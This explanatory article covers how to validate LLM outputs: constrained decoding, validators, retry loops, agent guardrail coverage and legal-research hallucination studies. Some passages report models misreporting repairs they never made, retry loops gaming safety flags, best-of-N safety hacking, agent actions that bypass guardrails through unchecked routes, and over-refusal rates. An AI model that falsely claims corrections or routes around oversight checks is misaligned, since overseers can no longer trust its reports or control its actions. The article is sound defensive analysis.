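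The third gap is that no provider enforces the whole of JSON Schema. *ExtractBench* found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only a subset and reject some schemas. With structured outputs on, no model it tested produced a valid result for US companies' annual and quarterly reports, or for résumés. Even when a provider accepted a schema, the extracted values could be less accurate than without the constraint. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) adds that providers differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, and that enforcement can change from one version to the next. The clinic should therefore keep a few test requests that ask the model for a forbidden drug or an excessive dose, and rerun them after every update.

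### How masking shifts the probabilities

Masking can also make some permitted texts far more common than they should be, because it looks only one token ahead. In a small example from Alpay and Senturk, the only permitted texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", it stops with probability 0.1. After "b", it writes "a" with probability only 0.01, and we assume it then stops.

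Without the mask, the model would write exactly "a" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, so "ba" would make up about 6% of its permitted texts. The mask raises that share to 40%. It doesn't change the probabilities of the first letters, because both are permitted, but after "b" it forces a continuation that would otherwise have a probability of only 0.01.

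Software could get the right proportions by letting the model write freely and discarding every forbidden text, but in this example it would discard 93.6% of what the model writes. Several research groups have developed faster approximations.

None of these would fix the missing "cannot determine" option. In that example, the masked probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 are already in the right proportion, because the model gave 5 mg twice the probability of 10 mg. The harm comes from the schema leaving out "cannot determine", so an exact sampler would state a dose just as often.

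### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Developers have long suspected that models reason worse when they have to write in a format such as JSON. Researchers disagree about how much worse, and about whether the cause is the prompt's request for the format or the mask that enforces it.

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to asking for a format, rather than to enforcing it. They tested six open models and four commercial ones on questions in mathematics, science and logic. For the open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing in JSON, with or without the mask. But when the mask enforced XML, another data format, the accuracy of one of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, fell by 59 points in mathematics because it filled the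 answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite cause, which is enforcing JSON rather than asking for it. On 200 school mathematics problems, asking three open models for JSON lowered their scores only slightly or even raised them. Enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

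Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that masking maintained or improved accuracy as long as the prompt and the required format stayed the same. The gains were larger, up to 17.4%, when the schema also included a known property of the answer, such as having exactly four letters.

Part of the disagreement is about scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software cannot extract it, so a mask gets credit for making answers readable. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted outputs for the answer, so a mask gets much less credit in their tests. The first method is closer to the clinic's situation, since its pharmacy software can't read a malformed form. Nguyen's theorem also assumes that the model's reasoning stays the same. If the reasoning has to go into a JSON field, the mask may change it, and the theorem can't be used to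 predict whether the result will be better or worse. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B show that the loss can be large for a particular model even if the average is small.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a set format depends on how close it is to its limits. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% whether it answered freely or in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored 89% when it answered freely but 53% in JSON, largely because its answers hit the length limit. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%, and the loss remained when Fan gave it four times the space to answer. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, lost about five points on a harder set of problems.

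Haiku 4.5 is one of the commercial models that lost no accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Their results may differ from Fan's because the forms were different. Theirs had two fields, for the reasoning and the answer, while Fan's required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, among other things. If the forms explain the difference, an organisation can avoid much of the loss by using fewer fields. None of these studies covers the newest models, which may have more spare capacity, but Fan's result for Opus 4.7 suggests that even a strong model can lose accuracy on work that is hard for it.

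Studies agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason before the constraint begins. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then copy the answer into the format in a second request. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the models think first in a hidden scratchpad improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. In Fan's experiments, reasoning first recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines reasoning and formatting in one request, switching on the mask only when the model produces a chosen token. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens, whereas a second request nearly doubles the number of tokens.

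A developer can also accidentally prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, the model wrote only the function's values, with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. An assistant that submits renewals through a function could have the same problem. The clinic can let the model write freely before the call, but the mask does not restrict that text, so the software should pass on only the completed form.

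### From valid form to meaning

A model can satisfy an ordinary grammar with nonsense, because the grammar describes only form. Nagy and colleagues asked models to rewrite short programs as equivalent ones, with a mask that permitted only valid programs in a simple language. CodeLlama-7B answered with an English sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". Function calls in the simple language are written as a series of words, so the sentence counted as valid code.

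Their system, ChopChop, also checks what the text means. It represents all the programs that an unfinished text could still become and removes those that break the constraint. If none are left, it rejects the last token. In one example, the model has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and has written "1+2" so far. ChopChop rejects a plus sign, because that would fix the second number as 2, which is even. It accepts another digit, because the second number could still become an odd number such as 221.

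In the rewriting task, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B produced an equivalent program in none of 50 attempts without constraints, one with the grammar and 45 with ChopChop. Nagy and colleagues also had models write programs in TypeScript, a language whose compiler rejects programs that mix up types of value, such as numbers and text. CodeLlama-13B produced a program that compiled in 259 of 360 attempts without constraints, 236 with a grammar and 319 with type checking. Fewer programs compiled with the grammar because it covered only part of the language and blocked some programs that would have compiled. The extra checking usually took between 50 and 250 milliseconds per token, while the larger CodeLlama model took 81 milliseconds to produce a token without it.

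No check of unfinished programs can be both sound and complete for these types. ChopChop's check is complete, so it sometimes lets the model continue into a dead end. In one of the grammar-only runs, a model declared a value constant and later wrote code to change it. Type checking would block the change, but Nagy and colleagues found that a model usually can't recover once it has committed to a plan. The model may then fill the remaining space with comments or other useless code.

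Li and colleagues, at Netflix, obtained a stronger guarantee for scripts that a model writes while a video game is running. They prove that every script their decoder completes will run without errors and eventually stop. They achieved this mostly by restricting the programming language, which limits how often a loop can repeat, does not let a function call itself, and has no references to missing objects. In their tests, the method failed only when the model repeated itself until it hit the 1,500-token limit without finishing the script. The model generated about 8 tokens a second, compared with 19 without constraints.

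The clinic could use the same approach if its assistant wrote small programs, for example to calculate each patient's next renewal date. The guarantee would rule out crashes but not wrong dates, because a program that adds 82 days instead of 28 still runs without errors.

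## Checking the finished output

A valid form may still contain a dose that the doctor never prescribed. A validator runs on the completed draft and can compare it with other data, so it can detect this error if it has access to the patient's record. Vendors sell both deterministic and learned validators as guardrails, although the two support very different guarantees.

### Deterministic validators

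A deterministic validator tests an exactly defined property. A pattern specifies the form a value must take, such as a letter followed by digits for a diagnosis code. A schema lists the required fields and their types, and a range sets the minimum and maximum for a number. Other validators recompute values. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software vendor FlowX.AI that adds up the lines of an invoice and compares the result with the stated total. The system also checks that the invoice date comes before the due date and searches the source document for each value the model extracted.

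Many identifiers include a check digit calculated from the other digits. In an NHS number, which identifies a patient in England, the last digit is the check digit, and it lets a program detect any single mistyped digit. But another patient's number would pass the same test, so the clinic also has to compare the number with the patient's record.

If the program is correct, its verdict is certain for the property it tests but is no evidence about any other property. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) notes that substituting a proposed solution into an equation proves that it is a solution, but not that it is the only one. Similarly, if a patient asks for three drugs and the assistant drafts renewals for two, both drafts can pass every check. To detect the missing renewal, the clinic needs a list of the requested drugs from a source other than the assistant.

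### Learned validators

A deterministic validator can't test for open-textured terms such as "misleading" or "rude", but a learned one can estimate whether they apply. One kind is a classifier that scores each text, with software blocking the text if the score crosses a threshold. Another is LLM-as-a-judge, in which a second language model judges the output by following written instructions. Either method can support a statistical claim at best.

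*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) compared a deterministic validator with a language model reviewer on diagrams that show how the statements in an argument support each other. The test used 112 correct diagrams and 404 defective ones, made by planting structural faults in correct diagrams. The validator raised no false alarms on the originals and found all 404 defective diagrams, which was inevitable because every planted fault broke a rule it tests. The reviewer missed 4% of the faults in one class and 3% in another. However, it could detect a fault that nobody had anticipated, whereas the validator checks only what its schema declares.

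Guardrail products mix rule-based checks with checks made by a model. In Guardrails AI, a "validator" may be a pattern match or a classifier for toxic language. In NeMo Guardrails, an output check may run a developer's code or ask a language model whether the answer complies with a policy. Kezins and colleagues also blur the distinction by using "guardrail classifiers" for both rule-based systems and trained filters. Every check returns a pass or a fail, so a buyer cannot tell from a log of passes which verdicts were certain. To tell, the buyer needs to know whether a program or a model decides each check.

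### What a filter does to the error rate

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 drafts and 50 of them are wrong. A validator catches 90% of the wrong drafts but also blocks 2% of the correct ones.

| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Wrong drafts | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

The validator passes 936 drafts, of which 5 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.5%. A pharmacist who reviews the 64 blocked drafts will find nothing wrong with 19 of them, or 30%.

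The 0.5% error rate depends on how often the model is wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, the same validator would pass 784 good drafts and 20 wrong ones, an error rate of 2.5%. It also depends on which errors the vendor used to measure the 90% catch rate. A validator that catches 90% of altered digits may catch none of the drafts that renew a drug the patient has stopped taking.

### Retry loops

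Many systems send a failed output back to the model with a description of the fault and ask for a correction. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) tested this on 320 invented clinical cases with three small open models. Each model had to fill in a form with diagnosis codes, billing codes and prescription details. A program listed the fields that broke the schema, and the model could try again up to three times. The share of valid forms rose from 89% to 99%, though the third retry fixed none of the remaining invalid forms.

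Almost all the faults were in how the model wrote a value, such as "BD" for twice a day where the schema required "BID". Newer models make fewer such mistakes. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), three recent models each classified 250 security findings in a fixed format. In the single-pass runs, GPT-5.6 needed no repair requests, Sonnet 5 needed one, which worked, and GLM-5.2 needed seven.

Shen's schema also shows how a loop can make an output worse. It requires two safety flags, one for checking allergies and one for screening drug interactions, to be "true". If a model writes "false", the loop reports an error and asks for a correction, which the model can most easily make by writing "true". The output then passes even if nothing has checked the allergies. Shen did not evaluate clinical correctness, so the 99% describes only the format of the answers. The clinic should have its own program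 compare the drug with the allergy record and set the flag itself.

Retrying also changes which errors get through. Suppose the assistant answers a difficult request with a correct draft 10% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time, and the validator is the same as before. On each attempt, the chance that the assistant writes a correct draft and it passes is 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098, and the chance that it writes a wrong one and it passes is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. With a single attempt, 9% of such requests end in a wrong draft being approved. With up to ten independent attempts, 42% do. Without the loop, the validator would have sent most of these requests to a pharmacist.

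*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on programming tasks. Models tried repeatedly until a program passed a short set of tests, and the researchers then used a much larger set to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these. The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one that passed a penalty. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When the penalty for a wrong program was greater than 1, the best number could be zero. The models are now old, but the argument applies whenever a model is wrong more often on hard requests and the validator sometimes passes wrong outputs.

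When a model receives the validator's error messages, it can fix the reported faults and leave others in place. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, had models write configuration files for cloud servers. Three programs checked in turn whether each file was valid, whether it could produce a deployment plan, and whether it met the task's policy. GPT-4o passed all three checks on 131 of 186 tasks with documentation but no retries, and on 157 with up to three retries. Failures at the first check fell from 27 to 8 and at the second from 19 to 7, but failures at the policy check rose from 9 to 14.

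The retries had repaired files that used to fail early, and some of these then violated the policy. Among files that reached the policy check, the failure rate rose from 6.4% to 8.2%, which could be chance. But a system without that last check would have accepted all 14 files that failed it. When Jouini included the full policy in the prompt, only three files failed, so most of the earlier failures came from missing information rather than a lack of ability.

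A related design generates several drafts, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest quality score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that this can magnify the effect of a filter's rare mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe output. With *N* drafts, the chance that the system returns one of them is at least 1 − 0.99^*N*, or about 63% for 100 drafts and 99% for 500. This happens only if the unsafe outputs score highest, as they might in a clinic, where a confident draft may look better than one that asks for a blood test.

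These results suggest that the software running the loop should rerun every check on each revision and ignore what the model reports about its own corrections. In *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for summarising large collections of documents, the model sometimes returned the faulty text unchanged and reported that it had made the repairs. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) describes a tool that repairs web pages for disabled users and accepts a revision only if the number of violations falls and no new type appears. When its developers replaced the model with a program that wrote only harmful changes, the tool rejected all 126. The acceptance rule's guarantee covers only the aspects of the page that the automated checks test.

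Deterministic checks should also overrule learned ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how the developers of a self-improving agent spent six rounds rewriting a judge's instructions to try to improve it. The only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its answer, and the paper concludes that a judge's approval should never override a failed deterministic check. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends limiting retries to a fixed number, stopping as soon as a fault repeats, and then passing the case to a person or a stronger model. In a clinic, this could mean one or two retries for a badly written field and none for a dose above the limit, which should go straight to the pharmacist.

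### Proving something about a classifier

Testing is not the only way to assess a learned validator. Kezins and colleagues, whose proof of gaps in three toxicity classifiers appears earlier, relied on the simple form of a classifier's last step. By then, the network has turned the text into a list of numbers *x*. The score is

σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are fixed by training and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1 and always rises with its input. A box sets a smallest and a largest value for each *x*. To find the lowest score in the box, a program takes the smallest *x* wherever its weight *w* is positive and the largest wherever it is negative. If even that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

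Some of the harmful examples the researchers used to draw the boxes scored far below the threshold, so the gaps include real sentences that the classifiers miss. But this also means a box around all the examples was bound to fail, and ordinary testing would have found the same misses. The method would add more for a classifier that gets every known example right. Even then, the proof would cover only the last step, not the much larger network that turns text into *x*.

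The researchers also tried a weaker, probabilistic certificate. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful examples and calculated how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. They used two thresholds: one that balances the two kinds of error, and a strict one that catches all 100 harmful messages in a small test set. The last column below follows from the accuracy figures they report.

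| Classifier | Threshold | Fitted distribution above it | Harmless test messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Balanced | 55% | 6 of 100 |
| BERT | Strict | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | Balanced | 90% | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | Strict | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same for both | 80% | 3 of 100 |

BERT reached 100%, but at that threshold it blocks more than half of the harmless messages. The Llama classifier did best on the test messages but reached only 80% on the certificate. These percentages describe the fitted distribution, so how well they predict performance on real messages depends on how closely that distribution matches those messages.

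### HAIMEDA: both kinds of check in one workplace

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) present HAIMEDA, a system they built to draft reports on damaged medical devices. It uses each kind of check for the tasks it suits. The reports are for an expert witness in Germany, who provides them to insurers and courts. Confidentiality rules prevent him from sending case files to an outside provider, so HAIMEDA runs a small model on his own hardware.

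Before the model writes, a rule engine checks whether the input is sufficient. To describe the damage, for example, it requires the device's category and either its type and serial number or a description of the damage and the party involved. If required information is missing, the engine stops the process. After the model has written a chapter, a program extracts dates, identifiers and numbers and compares them with the input, treating "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date. For free text, the system calculates how similar each statement is to statements in the input. It shows any discrepancy to the expert, who must approve the final report.

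To test the checks, Sigloch and Benzmüller removed information from real reports or inserted false information, with 100 runs for each component. The rule engine detected every missing required input. The other checks detected 83% of invented dates, identifiers and numbers, 76% of invented phrases and 72% of invented statements. They detected 90% of missing values but only 65% of missing statements.

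The 83% is lower than one might expect from a deterministic comparison. The comparison is exact, but it can only use values that the program's patterns have recognised in the text, and some of the altered identifiers were embedded in prose. The reported rates cover only detection, not how often the system flags correct statements.

The expert also completed three standardised reports with HAIMEDA and three without. With HAIMEDA, writing time fell by half and document research by a third, but the final review took twice as long. Overall, he saved 30% of his time. This is weak evidence about other workplaces, because it comes from six reports by one expert, who had also helped to design the system. Still, a vendor that counts only writing time will overstate the saving, because it leaves out the longer review. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not test whether the expert would come to accept drafts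 too readily after months of use.

### Missed personal data and blocked questions

Pattern-based and classifier-based validators for personal data fail in different ways. A pattern will find a ten-digit patient number or an email address, but not "the head teacher in our village who had a transplant last spring", which identifies someone without a name or a number. A classifier may detect such a description, but it will miss some and also flag harmless text. Deliberate evasion raises these error rates.

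A stricter validator misses less but blocks more legitimate questions. A pharmacist may need to ask about overdoses, and a defence lawyer may need to ask how a fraud worked. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 250 harmless questions, many of them on alarming subjects, and 200 harmful ones. It compared three guards around the same model. The first put the policy in the prompt, and the second used another call to the model as a judge. In the third, also called PL-Guard, the model estimates the probability of 16 facts, such as whether the request is harmful, and a logic program combines these estimates under written rules.

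| Guard | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

No guard is best on both measures. PL-Guard let through 1 harmful answer and refused 36 harmless questions, while the judge let through 12 and refused 13. PL-Guard's rules make each decision easier to inspect but not certain, because a model still estimates the facts. The questions were not specifically medical or legal, so a clinic or law firm would have to repeat the test with its own questions.

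The figures in the table come from a separate language model that graded the answers. Chatterji and colleagues also graded them with a deterministic program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". By the program's count, the model with the policy in its prompt refused 98.8% of the harmless questions, compared with 33.2% in the table. The program's verdicts are repeatable, but it can mistake a careful answer for a refusal, so the phrases are a poor test of whether the model answered the question.

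### Actions that no check inspects

Even a perfect validator can't check an output that never reaches it. This matters most for agents, which can act in many ways. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool over the network, writing a file directly or starting a process that continues in the background. They then identify which routes each of several common designs inspects.

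A gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools on the network, checks one route in its basic form and three if all the tools connect through it. Permission checks built into the agent's own software cover five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover at least 13, but it detects only low-level events, such as a file being opened, and can't determine which tool the agent was using or why. The designs outside the kernel, even combined, leave five routes unchecked.

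The researchers checked part of this analysis by running 15 actions across four of the routes while a separate sensor recorded what happened on the computer. With both a gateway and built-in permission checks, the system inspected all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included direct network connections and file writes. The one kernel product they tested inspected seven actions and missed eight, including all the tool calls, because it did not monitor every event available from the kernel. An inspected action reached the control, but the control may still have made the wrong decision about it.

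For the clinic, the simplest solution is to remove the assistant's other routes to the pharmacy rather than check them. If the assistant can run scripts, a script might contact the pharmacy without calling the prescription function. The clinic could take away the assistant's ability to run scripts and add a network filter that blocks all unapproved outgoing connections. In the experiment, such a filter stopped both direct network actions. The clinic should then compare the pharmacy's list of received prescriptions with the monitor's log, because a prescription that appears only in the pharmacy's list has bypassed the check.

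### Whether guardrails amount to risk management

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that organisations mistake guardrails for a way of managing legal risk. The article appeared on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. All three work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits if readers agree. They describe guardrails as cheap, general filters for things like banned words and toxic language. They say legal liability more often comes from plausible but inaccurate advice, or from decisions that disadvantage a protected group, and neither needs to contain a banned word. They recommend asking what the guardrails leave out and what happens when they fail, and testing how the system behaves in ordinary use as well as under attack.

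The best reply is that this definition is too narrow. A validator that recalculates a daily dose or compares a policy number with the customer's file addresses a specific risk in a specific sector. Răduță and colleagues treat such checks as one part of a larger system that also declines to answer when there is little evidence, logs every step and watches for rising error rates. By "zero hallucination" they mean that the system keeps the model's errors contained, not that the model makes none. But their insurance example uses invented figures, and even there the hallucination rate after the repair is 0.08. They also estimate the remaining errors by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

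The reply works for risks that show up in a single output, but not for discrimination, which may be visible only across many outputs. Suppose the renewal assistant refers patients who write in imperfect English to the pharmacist twice as often as others with the same needs. Every draft could still satisfy all three rules, so a validator that checks one draft at a time would miss the disparity. The clinic would have to compare outcomes between groups of patients and make somebody responsible for doing so.

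## Tying answers to retrieved documents

A validator can compare a drafted dose with the patient's record because both contain a number in a known field. It has no such field to check when a pharmacist asks how much of a drug a patient with failing kidneys can take, or when a lawyer asks whether a court can extend a deadline. For questions like these, developers use retrieval grounding, in which the model answers from fetched documents. Vendors have promised a lot for this method. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes an executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, as saying that retrieval grounding reduces hallucinations (false statements by the model) "to nearly zero".

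Retrieval grounding does make some properties of an answer exactly checkable. Whether the answer is right is usually not one of them.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose the clinic loads its prescribing guideline into such a system. The software splits each document into passages because it will later give the model only a few of them. A split can separate a rule from its exception. One passage might end with the general limit of 2,000 mg a day, and the next might begin with the limit of 1,000 mg for patients with reduced kidney function.

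Next, the software builds an index. It usually computes an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding as well and searches for the passages with the closest ones. Many systems also give credit for shared words. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use a formula of this kind in a system that checks financial figures. The score of passage *c* for query *q* is

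*S*(*q*, *c*) = cos(*e*(*q*), *e*(*c*)) + λ · *L*(*q*, *c*),

where *e* is the embedding, the cosine is largest when two embeddings point in the same direction, *L* rewards exact matches with the labels of table rows, and λ sets how much those matches count.

The search can miss the right passage because a passage worded like the question may not apply to it. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When they asked about a deadline under a bankruptcy rule, it cited a case about deadlines in the tax court.

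A second model often reranks the best matches by reading each one together with the question, and only the top few go to the answering model. A superseded guideline can outrank the current one if its wording is closer to the question. A clinic can prevent this by excluding expired versions before the search. A law firm can also filter by jurisdiction, but it is harder to record that a later court has rejected one part of a judgment.

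Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can misread it when writing the answer. For example, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised users' rights in what they created in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

The way a tool adds citations can also make errors harder to spot. In many answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the filter left the incorrect rule in the answer and removed the reader's best clue that it was wrong.

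### What a program can and cannot check

A program can check whether a cited document is in the collection, whether a quotation appears word for word in that document, and whether a figure in the answer matches one in the source. If the index records dates, the program can also check whether the document was in force on a given day.

The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool that checks whether cited US cases exist (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). It compares citations with the more than 18 million in the project's database and flags those it cannot find. A flagged case may be invented, or real but missing from the database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the coverage of the reference index determines the hallucination rate such a test reports, so two vendors' rates are comparable only if they used the same index.

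No exact check can establish that a retrieved passage supports a claim. In law, according to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source. A program also cannot establish that nothing relevant is missing, because the search may never have returned the missing passage.

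The clinic's software split the guideline in the wrong place, leaving the general dose limit in one passage and the limit for patients with reduced kidney function in the next. When a pharmacist asks for the highest daily dose for a patient with reduced kidney function, the search returns the first passage but not the second. The assistant answers that the limit is 2,000 mg a day, cites section 4 of the guideline and quotes it: "The daily dose must not exceed 2,000 mg." The answer is wrong for this patient, whose limit is 1,000 mg, but it passes every exact check because the guideline exists, the version is current, the quotation is accurate and the figure matches.

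Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about abortion law. It stated that the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still applied, and linked to a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, that describes the test. *Reynolds* is real and no court has overturned it, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A program that looked up every case named in the answer, as well as the one it linked to, could have caught the error. It would not catch an overruled rule that an answer repeats without naming the case.

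These errors often reach courts, which have sanctioned lawyers for them as well as for citing invented cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that checking whether the authority exists would not catch.

### The Stanford study of 2024

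The best-known test of commercial legal research tools is by Magesh and colleagues, most of whom were at Stanford. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice materials for the bar exam. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. In spring 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products, and GPT-4 without retrieval.

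The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer was correct if it was factually right and relevant, even if it left something out. A correct answer was grounded if its key statements cited valid and applicable sources, misgrounded if the cited sources did not support them, and ungrounded if it cited none. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. A fourth person, who saw only the written criteria, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first three graders on 85% of them.

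This definition of "grounded" is stricter than the usual one in computer science, which requires only that an answer follow from whatever passages the model received. The clinic's answer of 2,000 mg meets the usual one.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

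All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But much of the advantage of the two Thomson Reuters products came from declining to answer. Their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination.

The tools hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those by Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. A hallucination could have several causes, and the researchers inferred them from the lists of retrieved documents because they could not see which passages the model had received. Even so, better retrieval would probably have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool.

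Both vendors objected. Thomson Reuters first complained that the researchers had tested the wrong product (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). The original study covered only one of the company's tools, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practice guides rather than case law. The Stanford group replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

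Thomson Reuters also objected that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask, and reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests on typical questions. Magesh and colleagues accept part of this point. They chose hard questions to test the marketing claims, and say their rates are not estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use. Both results may therefore be right. But at 90% accuracy one answer in ten is still wrong, which is far more than "nearly zero".

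LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate. It explained that "hallucination-free linked legal citations" meant that each linked reference leads to a document the user can read, and that the company could not validate citations without links. A program can guarantee that a linked document exists, but that promise is very narrow. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

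### Where legal research tools stand now

The study no longer describes what the vendors sell. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

The largest later comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which put 200 US research questions from law firms to four products in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. In this test, access to a legal database improved the citations more than the answers. When the products gave an answer, the three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate. The specialist tools scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources.

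Lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the products. These scores combine accuracy, sources and presentation, and Vals AI notes that the lawyers' shorter answers may have left out required elements. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

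These accuracy rates are not comparable with the Stanford ones because the questions and grading differed. The choice of products also favours good results, because each vendor had to agree to the test and could withdraw before publication. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis is among the four.

Other evidence about those two companies' products is thin. In February 2025, three law librarians tried Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and a rival, Vincent AI, on three research scenarios. They found all three competent on basic questions but occasionally inconsistent, according to LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025). A US public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark. In *When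 Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026), the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability, describes how experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal on 50 of the benchmark's tasks. None of these sources gives an independent error rate for CoCounsel or Protégé.

The errors that matter most have changed with newer models. Hicks describes a 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey in which models wrote briefs using real court records. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on overturned decisions, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. Hicks recommends a different check for each fault. A citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a case, can catch overturned decisions. A careful reader can catch misstated ones, but only a lawyer who knows the client can catch needless concessions.

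### When the right source is missing

A retrieval system will sometimes fail to find the right passage, so it matters whether the model notices. Demir tested this with 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model must choose the holding (the legal point the case decided) from five candidates. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. He also added a sixth option, "none of these".

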